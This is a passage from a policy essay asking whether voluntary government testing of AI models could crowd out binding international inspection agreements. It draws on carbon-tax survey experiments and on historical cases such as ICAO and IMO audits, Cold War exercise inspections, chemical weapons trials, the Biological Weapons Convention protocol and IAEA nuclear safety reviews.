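Support fell in all seven comparisons, by between 8 and 19 percentage points. Three of the drops (both in experiment 1B and the one in experiment 4) were small enough that chance could plausibly explain each on its own. Hagmann and his co-authors pooled their environmental results and estimated an effect of 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.37), which social scientists would usually call small to moderate. In experiment 1B, stressing the cost of the tax lowered support by 26 points, about three times as much as offering the nudge did.

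Two further checks help explain the drop. In experiment 2, some participants were offered a retirement savings nudge instead of the energy one, and support for the carbon tax stayed at 44%. People were therefore not simply reluctant to choose two policies, since the nudge displaced the tax only when both addressed the same problem. In experiment 3A, deciding on the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge, which stayed around 86%.

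The first check matters for treaties because voluntary testing should mainly weaken support for measures that people think address the same problem, most obviously mandatory testing. Voters may think a cap on computing power addresses a different problem, in which case the Network would weaken support for it less.

### When people look back on their own efforts

Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, asked participants from households in Japan to tick off the energy-saving actions they had taken. Those who did so were less likely to support raising the national carbon tax. He argued that the list made people feel that enough progress had already been made.

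Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown (2022), in *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support*, found something similar in New Zealand. They sampled 1,846 self-described owners of lifestyle blocks, which are small rural properties. Some of them first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste at home. According to Landcare Research, reading this lowered support for climate policy in farming and was less likely to lower support for biodiversity policy. As in the carbon tax experiments, the effect was greater where the voluntary act and the policy concerned the same problem.

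Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021) present the main challenge to these findings in *Moderating spillover*. They suspected that Werfel's result depended on the checklist and on who would pay the tax. In their first study, they recruited 3,373 people online from 13 American states and the District of Columbia, and kept 3,182 after removing suspicious or careless responses. One group ticked off 13 common ways to save energy. A second group did the same and then wrote a sentence or two about how these actions related to their values. A control group did neither. Everyone then rated a state carbon tax on a seven-point scale. Half read that it would cost the average consumer about $60 a month, and the rest that polluting industries would pay.

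The checklist lowered support only when individuals would bear the cost and participants had not connected their actions with their values. When participants had made that connection, support for the tax rose. Sparkman and colleagues had planned for about 500 people in each of the six groups, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.18 standard deviations. The study would probably have detected an effect as large as the 0.30 in the carbon tax experiments. Displacement therefore seems to depend a good deal on circumstances.

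I don't think AI testing is safe from displacement just because developers would bear most of the direct cost of mandatory tests. Sparkman's explanation is that people who have done their share feel that industry should now do its own, but in AI testing, industry is the party that has already volunteered. Malhotra and his colleagues found displacement in that situation. The evidence on cost is also mixed, because the nudge in experiment 1B lowered support by about 8 points whether or not the description stressed what the tax would cost.

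### Telling people about the limits

Hagmann's experiment 4 has the finding most relevant to AI testing. Some participants read, before deciding on the tax, that the energy nudge would have only a small total effect and that most carbon emissions came from other sources. Of these participants, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of people who considered the nudge first without this information and 70% of people who considered the tax first. The short correction seems to have entirely removed the nudge's negative effect on support for the tax.

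The correction worked at least partly by changing what people believed. Participants in most of the experiments had rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax, and so had the policy school graduates. In experiment 4, people who read the correction lowered their average rating of the nudge from 3.1 to 2.4 on a five-point scale. But support for the nudge was similar with the correction (79%) and without it (82%), and chance could easily explain the difference.

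Ignorance does not fully explain the effect, because the nudge reduced support for the tax even among participants who already knew that the tax would do more. Hagmann and his co-authors suggest that people want to avoid a painful measure and so are glad to believe that an easy one will work, which is harder just after reading that it achieves little. In another group, which learned that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes, support for the carbon tax rose to 73%.

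This evidence is promising, but it comes from one experiment with fewer than 200 people per group. A study of that size has only about an even chance of detecting a true drop from 70% to 60%. The gain from the correction, 11 points before rounding, has a confidence interval of roughly 1 to 21 points, so the correction could fully reverse the loss of support or only slightly reduce it.

An equivalent correction for AI would explain that developers can refuse a test and decide for themselves whether to release a model after one. Hagmann's participants read about a limit on how much a policy would achieve, and readers might not draw the same conclusion from limits on an evaluator's authority. AISI already avoids one misleading signal by refusing to label models "safe", but its reports on particular models may still give the impression that somebody is in charge of those models.

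In *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, Raimi (2021) proposes the related remedy of presenting a voluntary act as a step towards a larger goal. An evaluator could describe its tests as preparation for mandatory ones. This would be awkward for the Network because its members have not agreed that mandatory tests are the goal.

A survey experiment could test this for AI at low cost. One group would read nothing about government testing, a second would read a news story about it, and a third would read the same story with a sentence stating explicitly that developers can refuse. Everyone would then rate a law giving evaluators a right of access. About 350 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in support from 70% to 60%. A fourth group could read about the Network as well as national testing, which would separate the Network's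 effect from that of evaluators in general, something none of the existing experiments can do.

### From opinion to laws and treaties

Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence that a voluntary measure can change what people say they want, but they are much weaker evidence about what governments do. Most of Hagmann's participants answered a five-minute online survey for 50 cents and had no chance to hear from campaigners or opposition politicians. The effect may fade within a week, or grow if ministers repeat the reassuring news for years.

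A drop in support also may not change the outcome. In five of the seven comparisons in the table, a majority favoured the tax before the nudge was introduced, and in four of those five a majority still favoured it afterwards. Displacement matters most when support is already close to the level a government needs to act.

The studies of officials and policy graduates are somewhat closer to real decisions. In experiment 3B, 54% of the full sample of 641 graduates had held a job that involved public policy, and the nudge lowered support for the tax among these people too, so expertise evidently doesn't prevent the effect. But the participants gave personal opinions about an imaginary choice. A ministry drafting an AI law also has to deal with lobbying, its budget and other departments, and Hagmann and his co-authors acknowledge that they cannot tell how much such processes would limit the effect.

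These experiments are even weaker evidence about treaties, because negotiators follow instructions from their governments and respond to what other governments offer. Nobody has run an experiment on whether membership of a voluntary network makes negotiators less willing to accept inspections, and a survey of American voters could reveal little about the choices of Chinese officials. To learn how states behave, one has to look at which inspection schemes that began as voluntary later became binding.

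## Voluntary inspection schemes that became binding

Governments have several times agreed to inspections that they could decline and later given up the right to decline them. They did so with aviation safety, shipping and military exercises in Europe. They also practised inspecting their own chemical plants while negotiating the compulsory inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Supporters of the Network can cite all four cases as examples of voluntary inspections becoming binding. But the order of events is weak evidence by itself that the voluntary scheme led to the binding one, because a war, a run of accidents or a new leader might have produced the binding scheme anyway.

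### Aviation safety audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency that sets standards for civil aviation. A treaty requires its members to supervise their own airlines, pilots and aircraft. *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)* reports that members at ICAO's 1992 assembly voiced concern that some governments seemed unable to do this.

In 1995, ICAO set up a programme to assess willing governments. ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* explains that member states funded it through voluntary contributions and that it covered only personnel licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness. ICAO assessed 67 states within two years and shared each state's results only with that state.

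The assessments confirmed that weak supervision was a worldwide problem. ICAO took the overall results to a 1997 conference of the heads of national aviation authorities, who made 38 recommendations, including one for mandatory audits. ICAO's assembly approved the recommendations on 2 October 1998. FlightGlobal reported that members also agreed to use the audits only for safety, so that nobody could exploit them for commercial gain. Compulsory audits began on 1 January 1999, about four years after the voluntary programme did.

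From then on, every member had to sign a standard memorandum with ICAO, unaltered. ICAO planned to audit every member within three years and then return to check on progress. One argument for a universal programme was that every state would face the same criteria and methods. Governments that had already volunteered had some reason to like this, since their neighbours would now face the same audit.

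ICAO then shared the audit results more widely, in stages. From 1999, every member could read a summary of each audit on a secure website. From 2004, members could read the whole report and the public could read a summary. In 2007, members asked ICAO to identify the most serious problems and show them to all members immediately if the state concerned failed to fix them. In 2010, they told ICAO's council to find a way to make those problems public too. This should encourage people who worry about entrenchment, because confidentiality was a basic term of the voluntary programme and ICAO began to relax it as soon as states could no longer refuse an audit.

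An ICAO history attributes the change to the initial success of the voluntary programme, while ICAO's description of the present audits attributes it to widespread concern about safety oversight. The two explanations are broadly compatible, because the assessments documented a problem that had previously only been suspected of some governments. The findings also went to a conference that acted on them within months. This is probably the best evidence from the four cases that a voluntary stage helped cause a binding one.

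However, this evidence comes mainly from ICAO's account of its own success, and ICAO was not neutral. Graham Warwick, who covered the 1998 assembly, reported that ICAO itself had started the move towards mandatory audits and wider disclosure. By then, about 85 states had asked for a voluntary audit and ICAO had completed 70. ICAO's president, Assad Kotaite, called the voluntary programme very successful, but fewer than half of the members had asked to take part.

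The United States also put pressure on other governments. In the early 1990s, its Federal Aviation Administration began to judge for itself whether foreign governments supervised their airlines properly, and airlines from a country that failed could not add flights to the United States. A government that expected the United States to judge it anyway had less to lose from an ICAO audit, and might even have preferred common criteria to American ones. This pressure may explain why states accepted audits at all, and ICAO's findings may explain why they wanted every state audited.

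Because of the American assessments, governments faced something like the threat of a law in Segerson and Miceli's model. The Network has no such threat behind it, though one might arise if the regulators of a large market refused models from countries whose testing they didn't trust.

Aviation audits are also an imperfect analogy for AI testing. ICAO's auditors examine how well a government supervises its aviation industry. The AI equivalent would be a team from the Network checking whether AISI or CAISI tests models competently, and OpenAI and Anthropic would be closer to the airlines. Governments had also accepted the underlying duties decades earlier, in the 1944 convention that created ICAO. The 1999 reform only made the audits compulsory, whereas an AI treaty would have to create both the duties and the compulsory audits.

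### Audits of maritime administrations

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, had much the same problem as ICAO. It writes rules for ships but relies on governments, especially those that register the ships, to enforce them. In a presentation on its audit scheme, the IMO acknowledges that it has no powers of its own to enforce the rules or monitor compliance.

Nineteen member states proposed an audit scheme in June 2002, according to IMO (2013). The assembly approved a voluntary version in November 2003, according to WMO's *International Maritime Organization Member State Audit Scheme (IMSAS)*. Governments were audited only if they asked to be. IMO's *Historic background* records audits of 67 member states, two associate members and five dependent territories between September 2006 and December 2015. ICAO had assessed 67 states in its first two years of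 assessments.

The audits became a treaty obligation in January 2016, just over nine years after the first voluntary audit and more than thirteen after the original proposal. IMO's assembly had made the decision well in advance. Lloyd's List's *Number of voluntary member state audits undertaken* called it a significant step but noted that the requirement was still several years away. The long notice gave governments time to prepare and probably made the decision easier to accept.

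IMO has disclosed less than ICAO about what its audits find. IMO's *Member State Audit Scheme* describes an audit as a comprehensive and objective assessment of the state's performance, and IMO uses the findings to decide where governments need technical help. This makes an audit easier to accept, since a government can treat a bad result as a reason to ask for assistance, but it also gives other governments less to act on.

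No single event seems to explain why the audits became mandatory. Two oil tankers, the *Erika* and the *Prestige*, sank off France and Spain in 1999 and 2002 and polluted long stretches of coast. The disasters may help explain why governments wanted audits, but they came too early to account for a mandate that took effect in 2016. The example of aviation might also have mattered, since ICAO's audits had been compulsory for more than three years when the nineteen states made their proposal.

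A better explanation is that IMO gradually tightened its own rules. It first issued guidelines on how governments should carry out its treaties, then a method for governments to assess themselves. It then approved voluntary audits and adopted a code as their standard. A later version of that code is the standard for today's compulsory audits. Abbott and Snidal thought soft law could develop in a similar way, becoming more precise first and more binding later. An outside shock is less necessary to explain the outcome here than in the other three cases.

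The methods therefore carried over almost unchanged. The organisation also kept using officials from its member states. IMO (2023) describes audit teams of people nominated by governments, working with IMO secretariat staff. A similar arrangement would suit the Network, whose members already have the technical staff.

Making audits compulsory greatly increased coverage. IMO says it had audited 168 states, or 94% of its members, by the end of its first compulsory cycle in 2026. Only 67 states had volunteered in nine years of apparently successful audits, so at least 101 of the 168 had their first audit after they lost the right to refuse. If governments with poor oversight were less likely to volunteer, which seems plausible, the voluntary scheme also missed many of the states that most needed an audit.

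The shipping case has the same limits for AI as the aviation case. IMO audits governments against treaties they have already accepted. Its code was therefore tied to binding obligations from the beginning, while the Network's first guidance document is not. The move from proposal to obligation also took thirteen years, which may be tolerable for an administration that registers ships, but the AI models that governments tested in 2024 were obsolete by 2026.

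### Military exercises in Europe

The Cold War case is more relevant than aviation or shipping to a treaty that would include the United States and China, because it was the only one of the three that required much trust between enemies.

In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, promised to announce their largest military exercises in Europe. The aim was to reduce the risk of a surprise attack or a war started by misunderstanding. Darilek (1998), in *East–West Confidence-Building*, notes that neutral and nonaligned countries championed these measures and that the superpowers did not genuinely welcome them. The state holding an exercise was free to decide whether to invite foreign observers.

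States made fairly limited use of the arrangement. An article for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which grew out of the Helsinki process, reports that states announced 72 large exercises between 1975 and 1986 and that observers attended 47 of them, under narrow restrictions. States also announced 53 smaller exercises, and observers attended 19 of those.

At first, the two alliances were about equally willing to announce exercises. By March 1978, according to Hansard (1978), NATO countries had announced seven with more than 25,000 troops and Warsaw Pact countries six. But Hansard's *Warsaw Pact Manoeuvres (Observers)* records a British minister's answer that his department had sent only three observers to Warsaw Pact exercises since Helsinki, two in 1978 and one in 1979.

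The most serious failure came in September 1981, when the Polish trade union Solidarity was challenging the communist government. The Soviet Union held an exercise called Zapad-81 with about 100,000 troops and didn't announce it. The Helsinki measures covered only a 250 km wide strip of Soviet territory, and Moscow claimed that the exercise had taken place outside it. Robert Barry, the chief American negotiator at the later Stockholm talks, described this excuse in the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Implementation of the Helsinki Accords* (1986), the record of a congressional hearing.

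Negotiators adopted much stronger terms in September 1986, and these took effect in January 1987, a little over eleven years after Helsinki.

| Term | Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of an exercise | 21 days, from 25,000 troops | 42 days, from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Soviet territory covered | A strip 250 km wide | Everything up to the Ural Mountains |
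| Observers | Invited if the host wished | Invited to every exercise with 17,000 troops or more, with exceptions for short alerts |
| Inspections | None | On request, up to three a year in each country |

OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) sets out how an inspection works. A state that doubts whether another is complying names the area it wants to inspect and gives its reasons. The other state may dispute the reasons but may not use the dispute to delay the inspection. It must reply within 24 hours and let up to four inspectors into the country within 36 hours of the request. The inspectors have 48 hours to inspect the area, on the ground or from the air. They then send a report to all the participating states, a step that had no equivalent in Helsinki.

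The right of access had limits. The inspected state could keep inspectors out of sensitive sites, although it was supposed to keep these sites as small as possible, and it could refuse a fourth inspection in the same year. Western governments wanted inspectors to fly in planes from neutral countries, but the Eastern side insisted on planes from the inspected country, which Barry admitted made aerial inspection less credible. AI evaluators face a similar difficulty when the developer supplies the model, the computers and the settings for a test.

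Stockholm was still a breakthrough because, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, the Soviet Union had never before accepted automatic inspections of conventional forces deep inside its territory. Joseph Schärli, who took part in the negotiations, later examined the first 18 inspections. The official reports suggested that states were willing to follow the rules, but he also mentioned rumours that some inspections had not respected the spirit of the agreement.

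The voluntary decade seems to have shaped the content of the compulsory inspections, because negotiators had learned fairly precisely from Helsinki's failures which terms to change. The wider zone closed the gap that Moscow had used to excuse Zapad-81, and compulsory invitations dealt with the poor record on observers. Barry testified that Eastern countries had invited observers to fewer than half of the exercises they announced.

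The decision to accept inspections had other causes. Darilek describes the stronger measures as partly a reaction to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the threats to Poland, which gave Western governments a reason to ask for more. According to the OSCE's article, follow-up conferences in Belgrade and Madrid produced no tangible progress on new measures, although the Madrid meeting agreed to hold the Stockholm talks. Those talks received an "unexpected boost" when Mikhail Gorbachev began to change Soviet policy. Barry also emphasised that the United States threatened to walk away from a weak agreement and that NATO stayed united.

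The timing supports the view that Gorbachev made the difference. In answers to questions from a hearing in March 1986, Barry wrote that the Soviet Union still had not accepted inspections at Stockholm. Ten years of announcements and occasional observers had not changed its position, but it accepted inspections that September, soon after a change of leadership. The end of the Cold War came later, so it can't be the cause, but the same shift in Soviet policy helped to bring about both that and the inspections.

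Even then, the Stockholm Document gave states a right of access that was politically but not legally binding. Barry explained that because the document was not a treaty, the remedies for a violation were inspection and the suspension of other states' obligations. He expected the first inspections to help create a model for the harder job of monitoring arms reductions. That job came with the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which was legally binding but has since collapsed. The rules on exercises became part of a series of later agreements called the Vienna Documents.

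Unlike AI testers, Helsinki inspectors watched armies, which belong to states. They often knew where to look because satellites could spot a large exercise, while a company can train a model inside an ordinary-looking data centre. But Helsinki had an advantage as preparation for a treaty between rivals, because both superpowers belonged from the start, whereas the Network lacks China. Soviet officers had to deal with Western requests, and Western governments could document Soviet evasion.

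### Practice inspections at chemical plants

The chemical weapons case is the closest to AI in one important respect, because many of the inspected sites would belong to private companies with trade secrets to protect. Lewis (1989), in *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban*, reported that the United States, Sweden, Hungary, Italy, the Soviet Union and Brazil had recently held mock inspections of their own chemical plants. The inspections were meant to find out how inspectors could tell whether a plant was making chemicals for weapons, and to get private industry used to official visits.

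Each government organised the inspection on its own territory, so no foreign state gained a right of entry. Governments reported what they had learned to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where the talks were taking place. The Conference's *National trial inspections* (June 1989) is the chairman's final report on the early trials. Egypt later submitted a report and France submitted one on its second trial, according to a Conference list of documents. New Zealand submitted a report in 1991. In the early 1990s, EER Systems Corporation, a contractor for the US arms control agency, analysed more than 40 trials at military and civilian sites.

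These reports were about procedures. A government inspecting its own factory has little reason to publish an adverse finding, so the trials could not show what would happen when an inspector and a host disagreed. Some governments came closer to testing this with joint exercises. A 1991 Conference on Disarmament document lists a report on two joint practice "challenge" inspections, the kind in which one state demands access to a site in another because it suspects a violation.

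The trials did not cause the binding obligation, because governments were already negotiating it. The United States had proposed challenge inspections in a 1984 draft treaty, several years before the mock inspections that Lewis described. The strongest opponents of foreign inspectors had also begun to let them in by the time of the chemical trials. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's missile sites under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and the inspections began in 1988.

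Outside events provided much of the political pressure. UNIDIR's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide to the talks by the UN's disarmament research institute, has sections on the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war and their spread to more countries. In May 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would give up its right to retaliate with chemical weapons once the treaty took effect. According to GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, this removed one obstacle to an agreement.

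Trial inspections did not settle the hardest political question either, which was the scope of challenge inspections. At the end of 1990, after nearly two years of government trials, Graham Cooper, a technical adviser to the British delegation, wrote in *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990) that it still presented "a particular difficulty". GAO listed the same issue as unresolved the following year. Trials could not resolve it because negotiators had to decide how much intrusion their governments would tolerate.

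The trials could make inspections more practical and less frightening to industry. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, saw an unavoidable trade-off between gathering enough information to verify the treaty and protecting companies' secrets. It concluded that companies could reduce the risk by preparing in advance. Analysts also drew on the trials when considering how the treaty should protect confidential information. In the earlier calculation, the trials mainly raised feasibility, though they may have raised political pressure a little by giving companies one less reason to object.

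The treaty opened for signature in January 1993, about four years after the first reports of mock inspections, and took effect in 1997. Of the four conversions, only aviation's was faster. In both cases, governments began with a clear binding goal or duty.

When CAISI tests an American company's model with the company's consent, the exercise is much like a national trial inspection. Both involve a government, a domestic company and a fear of leaking secrets. But the chemical inspectors were trying out the rules of a draft treaty, so they could check whether a procedure would reveal a violation and report back to the drafters. CAISI has no draft treaty to try out. If supporters of the Network want to follow the chemical precedent, they could write a sample commitment, such as a ban on releasing systems above a certain level of ability, and have evaluators practise checking whether a developer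 has kept it. This would also reveal which skills the evaluators lack.

### The seismologists and the nuclear test ban

Supporters of technical cooperation on AI often look to the Group of Scientific Experts, which the Geneva disarmament talks set up in July 1976 to work out how countries could jointly detect underground nuclear explosions. The group had no power to inspect anyone. Its members designed ways of exchanging earthquake data and tested them in three large international exercises, the last of which began running continuously in January 1995. During the period covered by a Conference on Disarmament progress report on the second exercise, experts from 32 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China, India and Pakistan, presented national work to the group. Much of the group's work carried over into the test-ban treaty's verification system. Ringdal (1996), a Norwegian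 seismologist, wrote that seismic monitoring was the most developed of the treaty's four planned monitoring methods largely because of the group. He then spent nearly twenty years as a task leader on verification for the treaty's preparatory commission, according to NORSAR, the Norwegian seismic research institute. North and Stead describe how the third exercise's prototype data centre, which had collected data from more than 200 stations and other facilities, handed over to the treaty organisation's own centre in February 2000. But the experts had worked together for twenty years before the treaty opened for signature in 1996, and it still has not entered into force because several states whose ratification is required have not ratified it. The monitoring stations operate today, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. The group's history is therefore good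 evidence that a technical network can build much of a verification system in advance, even with rivals as members, and fairly strong evidence that having such a system ready is not enough to make governments accept binding inspections.

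## Voluntary inspection schemes that stayed voluntary

Governments have relied on voluntary checks in biological research and nuclear power for decades, and attempts to add binding ones have failed. Critics of the Network could cite both failures as evidence that voluntary schemes displace binding ones, but the binding schemes may have been unattainable for other reasons. If a voluntary scheme blocked a binding one, opponents of the binding scheme should have argued that the voluntary one was enough, or become more opposed after it began. If the binding scheme was unattainable anyway, their objections should make just as much sense had the voluntary scheme never existed.

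### Information exchanges on biological research

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectors. According to the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium, a network of European research institutes, France complained of the convention's "lamentable weaknesses" in 1982. The Soviet Union proposed adding a verification system in 1986, and France did so in 1991.

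In 1986, members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) agreed to exchange information every year. Governments fill in forms about their high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease and, since the exchange was widened in 1991, their biodefence research and any past weapons programmes. This is a political commitment with no legal force. Espona (2024), in *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives*, found that participation had grown in recent years but that only 54% of members sent in forms in 2023, some of them incomplete. The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt noted that participation had "never been satisfactory" and that members had not examined the system for the 20 years before 2011. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions* lists the governments that have sent forms, but the public can read a form only if the government agrees. The unit has no mandate to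 assess the forms' contents.

In 1992 Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had run a secret weapons programme in breach of the treaty. Members agreed in 1994 to negotiate a binding protocol, and talks began in 1995. The information exchange was about nine years old by then, but it had evidently not satisfied governments enough to prevent the talks.

The proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention would have required states to declare relevant sites, accept regular visits to some of them and allow investigations of suspected violations. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that delegates speaking for more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states endorsed it on 23 and 24 July. The United States rejected it on 25 July,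 and the talks collapsed (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*).

### Why the United States rejected the protocol

USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) reproduces the speech in which Donald Mahley, head of the American delegation, explained the decision. He argued mainly that inspections would not work. Companies make the ingredients of chemical weapons in a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, so inspectors can visit each plant repeatedly, but a government could turn almost any sizeable biological laboratory to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and the list kept changing. Inspectors would see a random sample of an almost random selection of sites, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. Mahley said that even the most intrusive visits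 physically possible would not produce reliable information.

He also thought the protocol would do the United States too much harm. The United States had described a more extensive biodefence programme than any other country in the talks, and visitors might learn the programme's secrets. Visitors might also infer a company's trade secrets from ordinary facts such as the capacity of its plant. Some countries wanted a protocol to end separate export controls on biological technology, but the United States refused to consider this.

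Mahley did not argue that the information exchange made a protocol unnecessary. He said the United States had raised the same concerns since 1995. He came closest to a displacement argument when he defended export controls, which supplier countries coordinate informally through the Australia Group. In that respect an informal arrangement did hinder a binding one, but it was the Australia Group rather than the information exchange.

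Governments don't always give their real reasons, and Pearson and his co-authors thought the rejection was a mistake. But later events also suggest the opposition was firm. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States that autumn, and the American government still opposed the protocol at the treaty's review conference in November.

The protocol might have failed even without the American rejection. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reported that some diplomats suspected certain delegations of endorsing the text to "score cheap points" because they expected the United States to reject it. The dispute over export controls was also unresolved.

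The information exchange therefore probably did not block the protocol in 2001. Its effect in 1986 and 1991 is harder to determine. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, describe the exchange as something members set up in the absence of a verification regime, which suggests that it was the option left to them. But agreeing on an exchange may also have made it easier for governments to drop the Soviet and French proposals, and the dates fit both explanations.

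AI falls between Mahley's two examples. Developers train the largest models in huge data centres, whose recognisable power and cooling equipment makes them more like chemical plants. Once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, people can copy it and run it on much less hardware, so inspectors would face a problem closer to the one in biology. Mahley's argument is therefore a stronger objection to a treaty that limits how people use models than to one that limits how companies train them.

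### Voluntary visits after the protocol failed

In 2011 France proposed that treaty members volunteer to review one another's work. Espona counts six such exercises between 2013 and 2022, hosted by France, the Benelux countries, Germany, Morocco, Georgia and Kyrgyzstan. The visits usually lasted about three days. In 2016, for instance, foreign experts visited a military microbiology institute in Munich. The host decided what the exercise would cover and what the guests could see, and generally chose the guests too. Altogether 43 states took part, and the United States joined five of the six exercises, more than any other country.

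Several governments object that such visits take the place of verification. Iran warned of "a false sense of assurance". Other non-aligned countries shared this view in 2013, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project, which reports on the treaty's meetings. Russia complained in a 2018 diplomatic note that one exercise created "an illusion of legitimacy and transparency". China said in 2022 that voluntary initiatives should contribute to a binding protocol and not hinder it.

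The suspicion is understandable, since the country that had rejected the protocol became the most frequent participant in the voluntary visits. But the first visit came 12 years after the rejection, so the visits could at most have delayed a new attempt. The visits have not taken verification off the agenda. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) includes measures on compliance and verification and leaves the earlier negotiating group's mandate intact. CBW Events, which reports on the meetings, notes that the chairman circulated a text in July 2025 with "possible legally-binding measures". But progress has been slow, and members held no substantive discussions at their annual meetings in 2023 and 2024.

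The objection can also be self-serving. A government that does not want foreign visitors can refuse voluntary reviews by insisting on a binding protocol, and it risks little as long as such a protocol remains unlikely.

### Safety reviews of nuclear power plants

The safety reviews that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out at nuclear power plants require an invitation, unlike its weapons inspections. A team of experts, drawn largely from other member countries, compares the plant's operations with the agency's non-binding standards and recommends improvements. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, counted 284 of these reviews in 34 countries between 1983 and June 2013. France had hosted 44, the United States 12 and India one. A separate programme reviews national regulators.

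The agency publishes reports only in some cases. It does not systematically track whether anyone follows its recommendations, because its members have not authorised it to oversee safety.

The companies that run nuclear plants have their own scheme, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which they founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster. Membership is voluntary, but GAO found that every nuclear operator in the world belonged and that members had to accept reviews. WANO keeps the results confidential unless the company agrees to release them.

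In March 2011 a tsunami about 13 metres high flooded Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut the power that cooled its reactors, and three melted down. The plant had never hosted an IAEA safety review, and neither had most other plants. The agency had reviewed Japan's regulator in 2007 and raised some of the problems that its experts found again after the accident, but it had not made a follow-up visit. The 2007 report did not mention that the regulator had become too close to the industry, which a commission set up by Japan's parliament later identified as a cause of lax oversight.

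### The attempts to make reviews compulsory

*A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015) reports that Russia and Switzerland proposed making the IAEA's reviews and standards compulsory. Yukiya Amano, the agency's head, made a milder proposal at a conference of ministers in June 2011. Governments would consent in advance to reviews, and the agency would pick plants at random. IAEA (2011) records that his proposals "enjoyed broad support". Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011) reports that later drafts removed the commitments.

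| Stage in 2011 | What governments would accept |
|---|---|
| Amano's proposal, June | Reviews of, for example, one plant in ten over three years, chosen at random, with reports shared among all members |
| Earlier August draft | No random choice or 10% target, but countries would "commit to periodically invite" reviews and host at least one plant review within three years |
| Draft of 29 August | Countries "strongly encouraged to voluntarily host" reviews |
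| Plan adopted in September | Reviews only at the request of the country concerned |

Amano's proposal would have increased the number of reviews only modestly, from an average of about nine a year since 1983 to about 15 (a tenth of the world's roughly 440 reactors over three years). The main change would have been that governments could no longer choose which plants the agency reviewed.

One Western diplomat told Reuters that governments became less willing to act as memories of the Fukushima accident faded. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Agency’s Board Adopts Safety Plan* (2011) reports that Canada called the plan "a timid response". It also quotes a diplomat who named Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Argentina as the main opponents of a stronger agency and said the United States was comfortable with the weaker text. Energy Daily's *Post Fukushima UN action plan approved* reports that diplomats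 blamed American pressure in particular. Russia had either changed its mind since the spring or disliked the proposed version.

Switzerland tried again in December 2013, when it proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1990s treaty that binds members to general principles and has them review one another's national reports. The amendment would have set specific safety targets for reactors, including existing ones. Nasralla (2015) reports in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* that the United States and Russia opposed it. In February 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration endorsing the amendment's main ideas.

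### Whether the voluntary reviews got in the way

In 2011 the opponents mainly objected to outside authority over their plants. Hibbs writes that China, India and the United States saw compulsory reviews as an incursion into their sovereignty. That objection would apply even if the IAEA had never reviewed a plant, so the 2011 proposals were probably unattainable.

Events in 2015 provide more evidence of displacement. Some diplomats argued that a tougher treaty could put off countries that were already reluctant to submit to peer review. A senior American official said that ratifying an amendment would have distracted members from achieving full participation. In effect, these opponents used the weakness of a scheme without enforcement as a reason not to strengthen it. According to Hibbs, opponents had also arranged a non-binding statement as the alternative before the conference began.

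But they had other strong reasons to refuse. American officials feared that the amendment would force older reactors to close because refitting them would be too expensive. Three-quarters of the members also had to ratify any amendment, which could have taken a decade or more. The non-binding alternative probably made the amendment easier to defeat, but the United States would likely have refused the amendment anyway.

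The European Union, by contrast, did make one kind of review compulsory for its members. GAO notes that an EU directive requires every member state to host an IAEA review of its regulator, and a follow-up, once every ten years. The UK government's *IAEA Action Plan UK progress report* (2013) traces the requirement to a 2009 directive, two years before Fukushima. The EU relied on the same agency and methods as the voluntary reviews elsewhere, so voluntary reviews do not always prevent binding ones. However, the EU already had a way to pass law that bound all its members.

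WANO also became stricter. Slides it presented in 2011 show that 21 power stations had missed its target for regular reviews, some going 10 to 13 years without one. *Moves to strengthen WANO* (World Nuclear News) reports that members voted unanimously that October for more frequent and broader reviews. GAO found that WANO then shortened the interval from six years to four and required a follow-up after two. WANO now also gives each plant a numerical safety rating, which Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) describes as confidential. Companies were evidently willing to accept frequent compulsory reviews when their peers conducted them and the public could not see the results.

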